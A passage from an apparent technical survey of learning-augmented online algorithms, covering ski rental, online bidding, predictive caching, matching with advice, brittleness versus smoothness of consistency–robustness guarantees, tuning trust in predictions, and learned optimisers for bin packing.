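| 3/4 | 75 / 133 | 2.33 | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |

The last row shows the largest difference. A deterministic skier who insists on a ratio of 2 gets no benefit from the prediction, while a randomised skier with the same bound on expected cost pays only 1.39 times the optimum if a prediction of a long season is right.

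Few problems have such a complete answer. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues, 2026) lists search games, the k-server problem and online bidding as the other main cases in which randomised trade-offs have been studied. In online bidding, every bid adds to the cost. A bidder who doubles each bid can scale the sequence so that one bid equals the predicted target. The bidder then pays twice the target if the prediction is right and at most four times the target otherwise. Degryse and colleagues show that a randomised bidder whose expected cost is at most four times the target (a robustness of 4) can pay as little as 1.20 times the target when the prediction is right, and that no bidder with that robustness can do better. For robustness below about 2.885, a small gap remains between the best known rule and the best known lower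 bound.

### Caching with predicted requests

The best offline rule for caching evicts the page whose next request is furthest away, so the natural prediction is the time of each page's next request. A computer could apply the offline rule to the predicted times, and if the predictions are exact, it would have as few faults as possible.

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii show that this rule can perform very badly even when the average error is small. Suppose that the cache holds two pages and the requests repeat a cycle of 101, with page a first and then b and c in turn, 50 times each. All but two of the predictions in each cycle are exact. The harmful error occurs at each request for a, when the predictor forecasts another request for a two steps later. Page a then always has the earliest predicted return, so the rule never evicts it, and b and c keep displacing each other. The rule has 100 faults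 per cycle, while the optimum has two. The total prediction error is 101 steps per cycle, an average of one step per request.

Evicting any page whose predicted time has passed does not fix the problem, as a similar example shows. The cache has room for three pages, and each cycle consists of one request for d followed by many rounds of a, b and c. If the predictions for a, b and c are always two steps too early, each becomes overdue and leaves the cache just before its next request, while d stays. In both examples, one useless page occupies the cache because its prediction never causes the rule to evict it.

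Lykouris and Vassilvitskii avoid this by building on the marking algorithm. Their version, Predictive Marker, uses the predictions only to choose among the unmarked pages, those without a request in the current phase. If an evicted page returns in the same phase, that eviction was a mistake, and making room for the page may cause another. The algorithm tolerates a chain of about H_k such mistakes and then evicts unmarked pages at random for the rest of the chain. Its competitive ratio is at most

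2 · min(1 + 2√(5η/OPT), 2H_k),

where η is the total error in the predicted times.

The square root arises because a long chain requires large errors. Each page in the chain was predicted to return later than the pages that followed it, but actually returned before them. The true order is the reverse of the predicted one, and reversing m pages takes a total error of at least m²/5. The bound is 2 with exact predictions and 4H_k with arbitrary ones, or 20.7 for a cache of 100 pages.

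Switching between two complete algorithms is a simpler fallback. The computer starts by following the predictions and counts the faults a trusted algorithm, such as LRU or the marking algorithm, would have had on the same requests. It switches whenever the algorithm it is following has had far more faults than the other. This keeps the total number of faults within a constant factor of the better algorithm's total.

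### Tests on recorded programs

*Robust Learning-Augmented Caching* (Chłędowski, Polak and colleagues, 2021) tested six such algorithms, some in more than one version, on memory requests recorded from 13 programs. Each cache held 16 items. The predictor was Parrot, a neural network trained to imitate the optimal eviction rule. Parrot can output either the item to evict or the time of an item's next request. The researchers trained it on the first 80% of each recording and tested it on the last 10%.

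The potential gain varied from program to program. In one, 4% of the requested items were in the cache under LRU, 32% under Parrot's choice of evictions and 37% under the optimum. In another, the optimum reached 25%, but LRU and Parrot's evictions both stayed at almost none. Predicting which item to evict usually worked better than predicting the times of future requests.

Deterministic switching between Parrot and the marking algorithm performed best. When Parrot was good, this method followed it more than 97% of the time and had only slightly more faults than Parrot alone. Versions that switch at random followed Parrot about 90% of the time and did clearly worse, because they took longer to settle on the better algorithm. Predictive Marker and the other more elaborate methods barely improved on the marking algorithm, even where Parrot alone was excellent.

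Chłędowski and colleagues then trained Parrot on only 1% of the training data. With either kind of output, it became worse than the marking algorithm on five programs. The deterministic switching rules stayed close to the marking algorithm on those programs, so following good predictions more closely didn't make them more vulnerable to bad ones. On one program, some combined algorithms beat both of their components, because each component was better on a different part of the recording.

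In these experiments, random switching and one of the elaborate methods did worse than plain deterministic switching, although both have better proved bounds. Asymptotic ratios ignore constant factors, which matter a lot when the cache has 16 places and LRU is already within a factor of 2 of the optimum on many programs. The experiments counted only faults, so they don't show whether a neural network could choose evictions quickly enough in a real memory system.

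### Perfect consistency with nearly optimal robustness

Learning-augmented algorithms based on marking could not achieve a robustness below roughly 2H_k, twice the best possible ratio, and many had a consistency of at least 2. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm with a consistency of exactly 1 and a robustness of H_k + O(1), where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on the cache size.

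Their algorithm tracks every set of pages that an optimal planner could have in its cache after serving the requests so far. The optimal cost rises only when a requested page is in none of these sets, and the algorithm then follows the prediction. Chen and colleagues prove that if the predictions are exact, using them only at these moments is enough to match the optimum.

At other faults, the algorithm can follow a prediction only if it has enough "prediction budget" left. The budget resets to a small number τ each time the optimal cost increases, and it grows when the algorithm's recent evictions have caused few faults compared with a trusted algorithm whose ratio is H_k. When the budget runs out, the algorithm evicts as the trusted algorithm would. A bad predictor can therefore add only a constant number of faults for each fault the optimal solution makes. Adding up the steps of the proof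 gives a robustness of H_k + 1 + τ. For a cache of 100 pages and τ = 1, this is about 7.2, compared with 20.7 for Predictive Marker.

Chen and colleagues also ran tests on recordings from the same family of programs, with 16 places in each cache. They used two simple predictors, PLECO and POPU, which estimate how likely each page is to be requested and derive a return time from that. The table gives average faults relative to the optimum, alongside the robustness proved for a cache of 16.

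| Algorithm | Robustness | With PLECO | With POPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following predictions blindly | unbounded | 1.40 | 1.26 |
| Predictive Marker | 13.5 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Switching between predictions and LRU | 32 | 1.29 | 1.23 |
| Chen and colleagues, τ = 1 | 5.4 | 1.25 | 1.22 |

Without predictions, LRU averaged 1.48 and the marking algorithm 1.39. The new algorithm did best with each predictor, but its lead over simple switching was small, even though its proved robustness is about six times better. On these programs, most of the improvement comes from having a usable prediction and any sensible fallback. The stronger guarantee is more useful to someone who expects requests or predictions much worse than those in the recordings.

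### Advice on matching

An algorithm can toss a coin once, at the start, to decide whether to follow a prediction or use a method with a worst-case guarantee. When the goal is to minimize costs, this mixture can lose the guarantee entirely. As Zhao and colleagues point out, if following the prediction has an unbounded ratio, then so does any mixture that follows it with positive probability. When the goal is to maximize rewards, the mixture keeps part of the guarantee, because following a bad prediction can do no worse than earn nothing. A more complex algorithm for rewards therefore has to outperform the coin toss to justify its complexity.

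The test case is online matching, a general form of the advertising problem. The algorithm knows the items and their values in advance and must assign them to requests that arrive over time. Each request can use only certain items, and the algorithm may split items and requests into fractions. As each request arrives, the advice suggests an assignment for it. An algorithm has robustness r if it earns at least r times the optimum on every input, and consistency c if it earns at least c times what the advice alone would have earned. This form of consistency also gives a smoothness guarantee. For example, if the advice would earn 90% of the optimum, the algorithm earns at least 0.9c times the optimum.

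The Balance rule guarantees 1 − 1/e without advice, so following the advice with probability p and Balance otherwise gives

robustness (1 − p)(1 − 1/e) and consistency p + (1 − p)(1 − 1/e).

For a robustness of 50%, p can be at most about 0.21, and the consistency is then 70.9%.

An algorithm can do better by comparing the values at stake. In a small example, item A is worth 100 and item B is worth 1. A request arrives that could use either, and the advice is to give it B and keep A for a later request that can use only A. Following the advice earns 101 if the later request comes and 1 if it doesn't, while giving away A at once earns 100 either way. An algorithm that compares these values can give away A and be within 1% of the better choice in both cases. One that tosses a fair coin to decide between following the advice and giving away A earns an average of only 50.5 when the advice is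 wrong.

*Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching* (Choo, Jin and Shin, 2025) turns this idea into a general algorithm. Balance discounts an item's value as the item gets used up, and in this version the discount also depends on the advice. The algorithm beats the coin toss throughout the range of robustness, which the algorithm of Mahdian and colleagues did for only part of the range. For a robustness of 50%, its consistency is 78.4%.

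When all items have the same value, the coin toss is harder to beat. Any assignment that leaves no usable item idle earns at least half the optimum, so an algorithm can follow the advice, fill in what the advice leaves out, and have a robustness of 50% without losing any consistency. For this case, Choo and colleagues give another algorithm, which sends each request to the advised item until a chosen fraction of that item is in use, and then to the least-used items available. If the fraction is 80%, its robustness is 57.4% and its consistency is 83.6%, while a coin toss with the same robustness has a consistency of 79.3%. In tests on artificial and real networks, both algorithms matched the optimum when the advice was perfect. Their results worsened gradually as the advice became noisier, and Balance eventually did better.

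Lindermayr, Megow and Paul (2026), in *Consistency–Robustness Tradeoffs for Online Bipartite Allocation with Multiple Stages*, improve the trade-off for items of different values. They also cover requests that arrive in k batches, as on a ride-hailing platform that collects bookings for a few seconds before assigning drivers. For a robustness R, up to the best possible without advice, their algorithm has a consistency of

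k(1 − R)^(1/k) + R − (k − 1).

As k grows, this approaches 1 + R + ln(1 − R), which they also achieve when requests arrive one at a time and their total number is unknown in advance.

The algorithm sets aside part of the value of each assignment as a reserve against bad future requests. For an assignment that the advice does not recommend, it adds just enough to the item's reserve to preserve the robustness guarantee. For an assignment that the advice recommends, it reduces the reserve to make the assignment more attractive, but never below the minimum that the remaining batches might require. In the last batch, no future requests remain, so it assigns whatever is left in the best way.

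The following values come from the formulas for a robustness of 50%.

| Batches | Best guarantee without advice | Consistency of a coin toss | Consistency of the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 73.2% | 83.0% |
| One request at a time | 63.2% | 70.9% | 80.7% |

Jin and Ma showed in 2022 that the figure for two batches is the best possible. For more batches, Lindermayr and colleagues know of no better general upper limit than the one for two, so the optimum for three batches at this robustness is between 88.1% and 91.4%.

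The advantage over the coin toss depends on each item having the same value for every request that can use it. Jin and Ma proved that the coin toss is the best possible combination for two batches if the value depends on the pair, as when a driver is worth more to a nearby passenger. Whether a third batch would allow anything better is an open question.

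## Why good guarantees for predictions do not ensure a good average

Consistency measures an algorithm's worst-case performance when predictions are exact, and robustness measures it when predictions are arbitrary. Neither depends on how often the predictor is right or how often each kind of input occurs. An algorithm with the best possible combination of the two can therefore perform worse on average than a rule that ignores predictions.

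### What the hedging skier pays on average

In the two-season example, skis cost 100 and a season lasts 20 days with probability 0.9 or 300 days with probability 0.1. With λ = 1/2, the deterministic rule of Kumar and colleagues buys after 50 days if the forecast is a long season and after 200 days if it is a short one. Suppose the predictor recognises a share q of the long seasons. Short seasons always cost 20, because they end before either purchase. A long season costs 150 if the predictor recognises it and 300 if not, so the average cost is

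0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (150q + 300(1 − q)) = 48 − 15q.

The break-even rule averages 38 without any forecast, so the predictions help only if q exceeds 2/3. Perfect predictions bring the average down to 33, which is still above the average of 30 for the rule tuned to the distribution. That rule rents for 20 days and then buys, without a forecast for the particular season. The average with perfect predictions is 3 higher because the skier hedges, renting for 50 days even after a correct forecast of a long season in case it is wrong.

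The predictor's accuracy is a poor guide to these costs. A predictor that always forecasts a short season is right 90% of the time, and a skier who uses it pays 48 on average. One that always forecasts a long season is right only 10% of the time, but the skier pays 33 on average, the same as with perfect predictions. Its wrong forecasts add no cost because a 20-day season ends before day 50.

A smoothness bound does not ensure a good average either. Benomar and Perchet tightened the earlier bound for this rule to a ratio of at most (1 + λ)(1 + η/OPT), where η is the error in the predicted season length. For λ = 1/2, multiplying by the optimum and averaging over seasons gives an average cost of at most 1.5 × 28 = 42, plus 1.5 times the average error. This bound exceeds break-even's 38 even if the error is always zero. It applies the factor 1.5 to every season, although only the long ones incur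 it.

### Brittleness

Real predictions are rarely exact, so a consistency guarantee is of little use if it disappears at the first small error. In some algorithms it does. Let x be the true value, y the prediction and r the robustness. An algorithm is brittle if, for every ε > 0,

the supremum of ALG(x, y) / OPT(x), over all x and y with |x − y| ≤ εx, equals r.

In other words, the worst ratio for nearly perfect predictions is already as bad as the worst ratio for useless ones.

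Line search shows how this happens. A searcher on an infinite line tries to reach a target by walking as little as possible, without knowing its distance or direction. Under the best deterministic rule without predictions, the searcher walks out and back in alternating directions, doubling the distance each time, which gives a ratio of 9. An algorithm by Spyros Angelopoulos makes each trip b times as long as the one before and scales the trips so that one turns back exactly at the predicted position. With b = 2, the consistency is 3 and the robustness is 9.

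Suppose the prediction is 1,024 steps to the right. The searcher makes trips of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, which add up to 2,046 steps with the returns, and then heads right for 1,024. If the target is there, the searcher has walked 3,070 steps, about three times the distance. If the target is at 1,025, the searcher turns back one step short of it, goes 2,048 steps to the left of the start, and finds it only on the next trip right, after 9,215 steps, about nine times the distance. Benomar and Perchet prove that an arbitrarily small underestimate can cause this jump from 3 to 9. Overestimates do much less harm, since the searcher still walks only about three times the distance to a target at 1,023.

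In one-way trading, brittleness is unavoidable for any algorithm with the best trade-off. The problem is a version of one-max search in which the trader may convert money a little at a time, and the prediction is the highest exchange rate. Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, prove that every Pareto-optimal algorithm for it is brittle. (An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other has better consistency without worse robustness, or the reverse.)

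Al-Binali's trader keeps as much money for the forecast rate as the tolerance allows, so a small forecast error can greatly worsen the result. Suppose rates lie between 1 and 100, the forecast peak is 50, and the trader insists on getting at least 20% of the best possible total. By the time the rate reaches 50, the trader has had to convert about half the money, and converting the rest at 50 brings the total to 69% of the best possible. But if the rate peaks at 49.9 and then collapses to 1, the trader still holds that half and ends up with 20%, less than the 27.6% guaranteed by the best rule without predictions. Holding back as much as possible gives the best result at exactly 50, so a trader cannot avoid this loss in performance without giving up some consistency.

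### The price of restoring smoothness

The searcher could aim 5% beyond the predicted position. This raises the consistency from 3 to 3.1 and covers underestimates of up to 5%, but the ratio still jumps to 9 for any larger underestimate.

Benomar and Perchet make the margin random. They multiply the prediction by 1 + ρξ, where ξ is a random positive number with mean 1 and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the margin. For b = 2, the expected ratio after an underestimate is at most

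3 + 2ρ + (12/ρ) · η/x.

With ρ = 0.1, the bound is 3.2 for an exact prediction, 3.32 for an underestimate of 0.1% and 4.4 for one of 1%. With ρ = 0.5, it is 4 for an exact prediction and only 4.24 for an error of 1%. The ratio never exceeds 9, whatever the random draw. The larger ρ thus worsens consistency but makes the bound rise less with small errors, so the best choice of ρ depends on how large the errors usually are.

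In one-max search, the same approach weakens the guarantees more. Benomar and Perchet randomise the price at which the seller accepts, which multiplies the guaranteed consistency and robustness by (1 − e^(−ρ))/ρ, or 0.79 for ρ = 0.5. Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* that this loss is avoidable. Their deterministic rule is smooth and has the best possible trade-off between consistency and robustness.

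Suppose again that prices lie between 1 and 100, and that the seller wants at least 5% of the best price on any input and at least 20% after an exact prediction. No deterministic seller can improve on this pair of guarantees. Under the earlier rule, from *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021), the seller accepts any price from about 7.4 upwards if the prediction is just below 20, but only prices of at least 20 once the prediction reaches 20. If the prediction is 20 and the best price is 19.9, the seller refuses every price and may end with 1.

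The new rule raises the threshold steadily, from 5 for a prediction of 5 to 20 for a prediction of 100. A seller with a prediction of 20 now accepts any price of at least 7.4, and so earns at least 37% of a best price of 19.9. Both guarantees still hold because the old threshold at that prediction was higher than a consistency of 20% requires. But if a prediction of 20 is exactly right, the seller may earn only 7.4 under the new rule, compared with 20 under the old one. An average over many such predictions would reflect this loss, although consistency and robustness do not.

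If a rule is smooth, a guarantee on its average performance can be calculated from the average accuracy of the predictions. In this example, the new rule always earns at least 20% of the best price multiplied by the accuracy, which Benomar and colleagues define as the smaller of the predicted and true best prices divided by the larger. If the accuracy averages 0.9, the rule earns at least 18% of the best price on average. This calculation cannot be done for a brittle rule, because even small errors reduce its guarantee to 5%.

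Elenter and colleagues instead let the user choose how much smoothness to require. The user specifies a performance profile, which sets the worst acceptable ratio for each range of the true peak, perhaps based on how accurate past predictions were. The algorithm checks whether any trader can meet the profile and, if so, produces a strategy that does. By the same calculation, the trader above can secure 59% for every peak from 45 up to 55, and 20% for all other peaks. The 59% guarantee is 10 percentage points lower than the brittle strategy's when the forecast is exact, but 39 points higher when the peak is 49.9.

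### Smoothness against average cost in ski rental

In ski rental, several rules share the best consistency and robustness, so a designer can vary smoothness while holding both fixed. After a forecast of a short season, the rule of Benomar and Perchet buys after

(1 + ρ(1/λ − 1)) · B days,

with ρ between 0 and 1. The setting ρ = 1 is the rule of Kumar and colleagues, and ρ = 0 means buying on the break-even day. After a forecast of a long season, the skier buys after λB days in every case. The ratio is at most 1 + λ + (1 + λ/ρ) · η/OPT, so a larger ρ makes the rule smoother.

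In the two-season example with λ = 1/2, an unrecognised long season costs 200 + 100ρ. All the rules in the table have a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 3.

| ρ | Buy after, if the forecast is short | Increase in the ratio bound per unit of η/OPT | Average cost, q = 0.5 | Average cost, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 days | no bound | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| 0.5 | 150 days | 2.0 | 38.0 | 34.0 |
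| 1 | 200 days | 1.5 | 40.5 | 34.5 |

The smoothest rule has the highest average because it waits longest after a forecast of a short season. It does so in case the season runs only slightly past 100 days, but in this example an unrecognised season always runs to 300. With ρ = 0 the average is 38 − 5q, which is never above the break-even rule's average.

Benomar and Perchet find the same conflict without fixing a distribution of season lengths. They assume that, for every season length, the forecast falls on the correct side of B with probability at least Q. Their bound on the expected ratio never decreases as ρ rises. For λ = 1/2 and Q = 0.9, it rises from 1.55 at ρ = 0 to 1.65 at ρ = 1. In their simulations, where skis cost 10 and season lengths were spread evenly up to 40 days, smaller values of ρ also gave lower average ratios. But with ρ = 0, the slightest noise in the forecasts raised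 the worst ratio over all seasons from 1.5 to about 1.7.

The ranking can reverse if most errors are small, because waiting longer then avoids buying just before the season ends. Which rule does better on average therefore depends on whether seasons that outlast a short forecast usually do so by a little or a lot.

### Guarantees for each prediction

The consistency of 1 + λ comes only from forecasts of long seasons, and a designer can often guarantee a better ratio once the forecast is known. For each prediction y, Li and colleagues define the prediction-specific consistency β_y as the worst ratio over inputs that agree with y, and the prediction-specific robustness γ_y as the worst ratio over all inputs. They call an algorithm strongly optimal if it has the best possible overall trade-off and no other algorithm improves β_y or γ_y for any single y without worsening the other.

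Their method finds such an algorithm in two stages. It first finds the lowest β_y that any rule can have for a given prediction y and a given cap on the ratio. It then chooses the rule with the lowest γ_y among those that meet the cap and have that β_y. For randomised ski rental, both stages are linear programs, which a computer can solve quickly.

For deterministic ski rental the answer is simple. With skis at 100 and a cap of 3 (λ = 1/2), it is as follows, ignoring rounding to whole days:

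| Forecast | Earlier rule: buy after | Consistency, robustness | New rule: buy after | Consistency, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 200 days | 1, 3 | 100 days | 1, 2 |
| 120 days | 50 days | 1.5, 3 | 120 days | 1.2, 2.2 |
| 300 days | 50 days | 1.5, 3 | 50 days | 1.5, 3 |

If the forecast is 20 days, buying on any day after day 20 gives a consistency of 1, so the second stage picks the break-even day. If the forecast is 120 days, renting to the end costs 120, while buying on day 50 costs 150.

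Li and colleagues summarise the gain by multiplying the two values. For a short forecast, the product falls from 1 + 1/λ to 2, improving by a factor of (1 + 1/λ)/2, or 1.5 in this example. They report this as the largest improvement for any forecast, but their formulas give a factor of 2.25 for a forecast of exactly 100 days, where the product falls from 4.5 to 2.

The new rule behaves like the rule with ρ = 0 in the two-season example, so it also averages 38 − 5q. It shares that rule's weakness when a season runs slightly longer than a forecast of 120 days, costing 220 compared with 150 under the earlier rule. Li and colleagues offer a version for one-max search that counts a prediction as accurate if it is within a chosen distance ε of the best price. For predictions in a middle range that ends just above √(LU), it sets the seller's threshold ε below the prediction. They leave a similar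 version for ski rental to future work.

The new randomised ski-rental rule was tested on a smartphone's record of when it read and wrote data. During each idle period, a controller must decide whether to stay ready, which is like renting, or switch to a deeper sleep state that takes more energy to leave. The test used the five largest recordings, four power states, and forecasts made by adding random noise to the true idle times, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for good forecasts and 20 for bad ones. The new rule had a lower average ratio than Kumar and colleagues' randomised rule, although both had a robustness of 3. When the forecasts were very good, following them blindly gave an even lower ratio. Because the noise was artificial, the test covers two extremes but does not show where a real predictor would fall.

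A trading test simulated selling one unit of the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, each month from January 2020 to December 2024. It used the previous month's highest price as a real but crude forecast. The table gives total earnings as a share of the best possible total.

| Rule | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| Prediction-specific, with error tolerance | 87.2% |
| Prediction-specific | 85.7% |
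| Five-year results of all the other methods | 82.4–84.4% |

The other methods included blind trust in the forecast, the square-root threshold and two earlier learning-augmented rules. A gain of about 3 percentage points over the best of them is useful, but 60 sales are a small sample, and one of the months contains the market shock of March 2020. The limits L and U were the lowest and highest prices of the same five years, which a real trader would not have known. The better result for the error-tolerant version fits the theory, since last month's high almost never equals this month's.

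### Distributions, stated uncertainty and corrupted guidance

A predicted distribution shows how uncertain the prediction is, which a single forecast does not, and it can lead to buying at a time that no single forecast would suggest. In an example from Kim and Fan, scaled here to skis that cost 90, the season lasts 60 or 180 days with equal probability. With λ = 1/3, the point-prediction rule buys after either 30 or 270 days, and either choice costs 120 on average. With the distribution, the skier can instead choose to rent for 60 days and then buy, which costs 105 on average and stays within the same cap.

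This comparison assumes that the point prediction is the same every season. If the predictor could distinguish short seasons from long ones, the point-prediction rule would cost 60 in short seasons and 120 in long ones, an average of 90. A distribution is more informative than a single number summarising it, but a good forecast for each season is more useful than knowing only how seasons vary.

Kim and Fan also tested a version of Kumar and colleagues' rule, with a cap of 1.7, that considers only whether a long season is more likely than a short one. When seasons lasted either 30 or 120 days, this simpler rule cost 24% more than the best uncapped rule, while Kim and Fan's own rule cost 4% more. When seasons were spread evenly from 1 to 100 days, the two rules differed by only about 2 percentage points. Knowing the whole distribution helps most when it has a gap in which the skier can safely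 buy.

The skier must still leave a margin for error when choosing the buying day. Cui and Dinitz's algorithm finds the best day for the predicted distribution and then waits √B days longer, or less if the prediction gives little chance of a season lasting that long. In the two-season example, the skier buys after 30 days instead of 20. This raises the average cost from 30 to 31 if the distribution is right. If short seasons turn out to last 22 days, the average cost is 32.8, compared with 120 without the margin. The margin would be too small if short seasons lasted more than 30 days.

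Another kind of predictor gives a range and a probability, such as "between 100 and 150 days, with 90% confidence". A method called conformal prediction can produce such ranges from a predictor's errors on past cases. *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions* (2023) judges algorithms by the worst expected ratio over all distributions of inputs that fall in the range with probability at least 1 − δ. This measure, the distributionally robust competitive ratio, comes out as

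(1 − δ) × consistency + δ × robustness,

where consistency now means the worst ratio over the whole range. It weights the two worst cases by how likely they are, so it comes closer to an average than either does alone. It is still pessimistic within each case, and it averages ratios instead of costs. The break-even rule has an average ratio of 1.1 in the two-season example, but its total spending is 36% above the optimal total, because the rare long seasons account for so much of the money. *Analyzing the effect of prediction accuracy on the distributionally-robust competitive ratio* (2026) studies how the measure changes with δ, so that a designer can judge whether more training data or a better learning method would be worth the expense.

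*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) replaces forecasts with suggested decisions for problems with long series of requests. Each suggestion is good with probability 1 − β; otherwise, an adversary who knows all the requests chooses it. The paper's method converts almost any ordinary online algorithm into one that uses these suggestions. At each step, the converted algorithm follows the suggestion with probability τ and otherwise decides as the original would. For the marking algorithm with a cache of 100 pages, setting τ = 1/2 gives a consistency of 4 and a robustness of 20.7. The model needs no measure of prediction error, but it treats bad suggestions as independent events, whereas a real predictor may fail for hours at a time. Dallot and colleagues also consider the model unsuitable for one-off decisions such as ski rental, where a count of bad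 suggestions does not reflect how wrong a suggestion was.

### Choosing λ from data

Let Q be the chance that the forecast falls on the correct side of B. If the designer knows Q, Benomar and Perchet's formulas give the best λ directly, by setting ρ = 0 and choosing λ to minimise their bound on the expected ratio.

| Q | Best λ | Bound on the expected ratio | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.81 | 2.6 |
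| 0.7 | 0.47 | 1.63 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 1.35 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 11.5 |

In the first row the forecast is no better than a coin toss, yet the bound is below 2, because following a coin toss is a way of randomising. In the last row, a designer who has come to rely on a predictor because it is 99% accurate may pay 11.5 times the optimum in a season when it fails.

These figures hold only if the forecast is right with probability Q in every kind of season. The predictor that always forecasts a short season is right 90% of the time in the two-season example, but it is never right in a long season, so the third row does not apply to it. It is also not enough for nine out of ten forecasts of a long season to come true, because the wrong ones may all precede seasons that end just after the purchase. The weighted formula for stated uncertainty covers this case, and with δ = 0.1 it gives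 a best λ of 1/3 and a bound of 1.6.

A more direct method is to replay past seasons using the predictor's forecasts for them, and pick the λ with the lowest average cost. The predictor must not have been trained on those seasons, or it will look more accurate than it is. The method also assumes that future seasons and forecast errors will resemble past ones, and it may need a long record. In the two-season example, the value of the forecasts depends on q, the share of long seasons recognised. A record of 100 seasons contains only about ten long ones, so an estimate of q near the critical value of 2/3 has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

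The average may also be about the same for very different settings. If q = 0.56, Kumar and colleagues' rule averages about 37.9 with both λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.89. The robustness is 6 with λ = 0.2 and 2.1 with λ = 0.89, so the designer should prefer the second setting. A designer who wants robustness of at most r can first require λ to be at least 1/(r − 1), then use the data only to choose among the remaining settings.

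As Zhao and colleagues point out, λ cannot depend on the error in the current case, because that error is known only once the outcome is. Someone who makes many decisions can adjust λ between them if the errors become known soon enough. The guarantees of Dallot and colleagues hold over every stretch of requests, so a separate monitor can estimate the predictor's recent accuracy and change τ along the way. A skier with a single season ahead has no recent errors to learn from and must set λ using past evidence or judgement.

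## Learned optimisers without a guarantee

The algorithms described so far combine a forecast with a hand-designed rule. In ski rental, a predictor outputs a number of days, and the rule turns that number into a buying day. A learned optimiser leaves out the rule and maps what the skier has seen so far directly to "rent" or "buy". Li and colleagues describe a neural network of this kind in their 2022 work on switching costs. At each step it receives the current information and the previous action, then outputs the next action. The designer doesn't have to choose a quantity to forecast, but the design doesn't limit the cost of a bad action.

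### Imitation, total cost and reinforcement learning

A designer can train such a model by imitation, which means running a good algorithm on past inputs, recording the algorithm's actions, and adjusting the model until its actions are close to the recorded ones. The model may copy another online rule or the offline optimum, which the designer can calculate for past inputs.

A model trained to copy the offline optimum can perform badly because the optimum depends on information about the future that the model won't have. In the two-season example, where skis cost 100 and seasons usually last 20 days but sometimes 300, the offline planner buys on the first morning of a long season and never buys in a short one. The records therefore contain no skier still renting on day 21. A model that copies the most common action rents on the first day and has no example to follow if the season continues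 past day 20. If it keeps renting, its average cost is 48, compared with 38 for the break-even rule and 30 for the best online rule.

Training on total cost avoids this problem. The designer runs the model through whole past inputs, adds up the costs of its actions, and adjusts the model to lower their total. Because each action affects the cost of the next, the adjustment must trace every action's effect through the later steps. This works well if costs vary smoothly with the actions. In ski rental they don't, since buying just before a season ends costs 100 more than not buying.

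Reinforcement learning does not need a smooth objective. The model chooses its actions partly at random, and training makes the actions from runs that score well more likely and those from runs that score badly less likely. This usually takes many runs in a simulator. Researchers have used it for online matching, and *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions its use for packing items into bins.

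### Why a low training average bounds nothing on a single input

Suppose that short seasons vary slightly around 20 days, and that a skier has records of ten seasons, nine of them short. On those records, the cheapest plan is to buy just after the length of the longest short season, at an average cost of about 30. But a new short season has a one-in-ten chance of outlasting all nine, in which case the skier pays about 120. The true average cost is therefore about 39, slightly worse than that of the break-even rule. With 100 records, 90 of them short, the chance falls to 1 in 91 and the true average to about 31. The extra data removes most of the increase in average cost, but the worst ratio is still about 6.

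More data also can't help a model too simple to represent a good rule, and it may not help if future inputs differ from past ones. For example, the 22-day seasons raised the tuned rule's average from 30 to 120. Designers can train on a wider range of distributions, but Li and colleagues point out that this still optimises for an average and doesn't guarantee a limit on the worst case.

Li and colleagues also calculate how quickly the ratio can grow with the model's error. Let x̃ₜ be the model's action at step t and xₜ* the offline optimum's. The error is at most ρ if

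the sum over t of ‖x̃ₜ − xₜ*‖² ≤ ρ · OPT.

Suppose that moving a distance d costs at least (α/2)d², and that the operating costs are m-strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards at least as steeply as (m/2)d². Over all inputs on which the error is at most ρ, the model's worst ratio is then at least

1 + (m + 2α)ρ/2.

A single wrong action can produce this extra cost. If the model is off by d at one step and right at every other, the operating cost can rise by (m/2)d², and moving away and moving back can each add (α/2)d².

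For example, let the operating cost be the squared distance from a target and the switching cost half the squared distance moved. Then m = 2 and α = 1, and the bound is 1 + 2ρ. The best possible ratio for an online algorithm in this setting is about 1.37, so a model whose error can reach 0.2 has a worse guarantee. The true ratio may be much higher than the bound. If operating costs can curve arbitrarily steeply, even a small error can add an arbitrarily large cost. Measuring a low ρ in tests doesn't establish a worst-case guarantee, because the measurement covers only the inputs tested.

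### Online bin packing

Bin packing has become the standard test for a newer kind of learned optimiser, a short program written by a language model. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must be placed immediately into a bin with enough room. The goal is to use as few bins of equal capacity as possible. First Fit puts each item into the earliest-opened bin with enough room, while Best Fit uses the fullest such bin. Both open a new bin only when no open bin has room.

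Suppose the capacity is 100 and six items of size 15 arrive, then six of size 34, then six of size 51. Both rules put the six smallest items into one bin, the next six into three bins, and each of the largest into its own bin, which makes ten bins. The optimum is six, with one item of each size in every bin. The ratio here is 1.67, and the competitive ratio of both rules is 1.7. First Fit's ratio cannot exceed 2 because it never leaves two bins that are both at most half full, since the items in the later bin would have fitted into the earlier one.

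The rules do much better on average. If sizes are spread evenly between zero and the full capacity, the share of wasted space tends to zero for both rules as the number of items grows. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found no earlier analysis of the two distributions that language-model researchers used. The first spreads sizes evenly from 20 to 100, with bins that hold 150. The second is a roughly bell-shaped Weibull distribution centred near 40, with bins that hold 100. The first has no small items, and the second has few.

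### Rules that language models found

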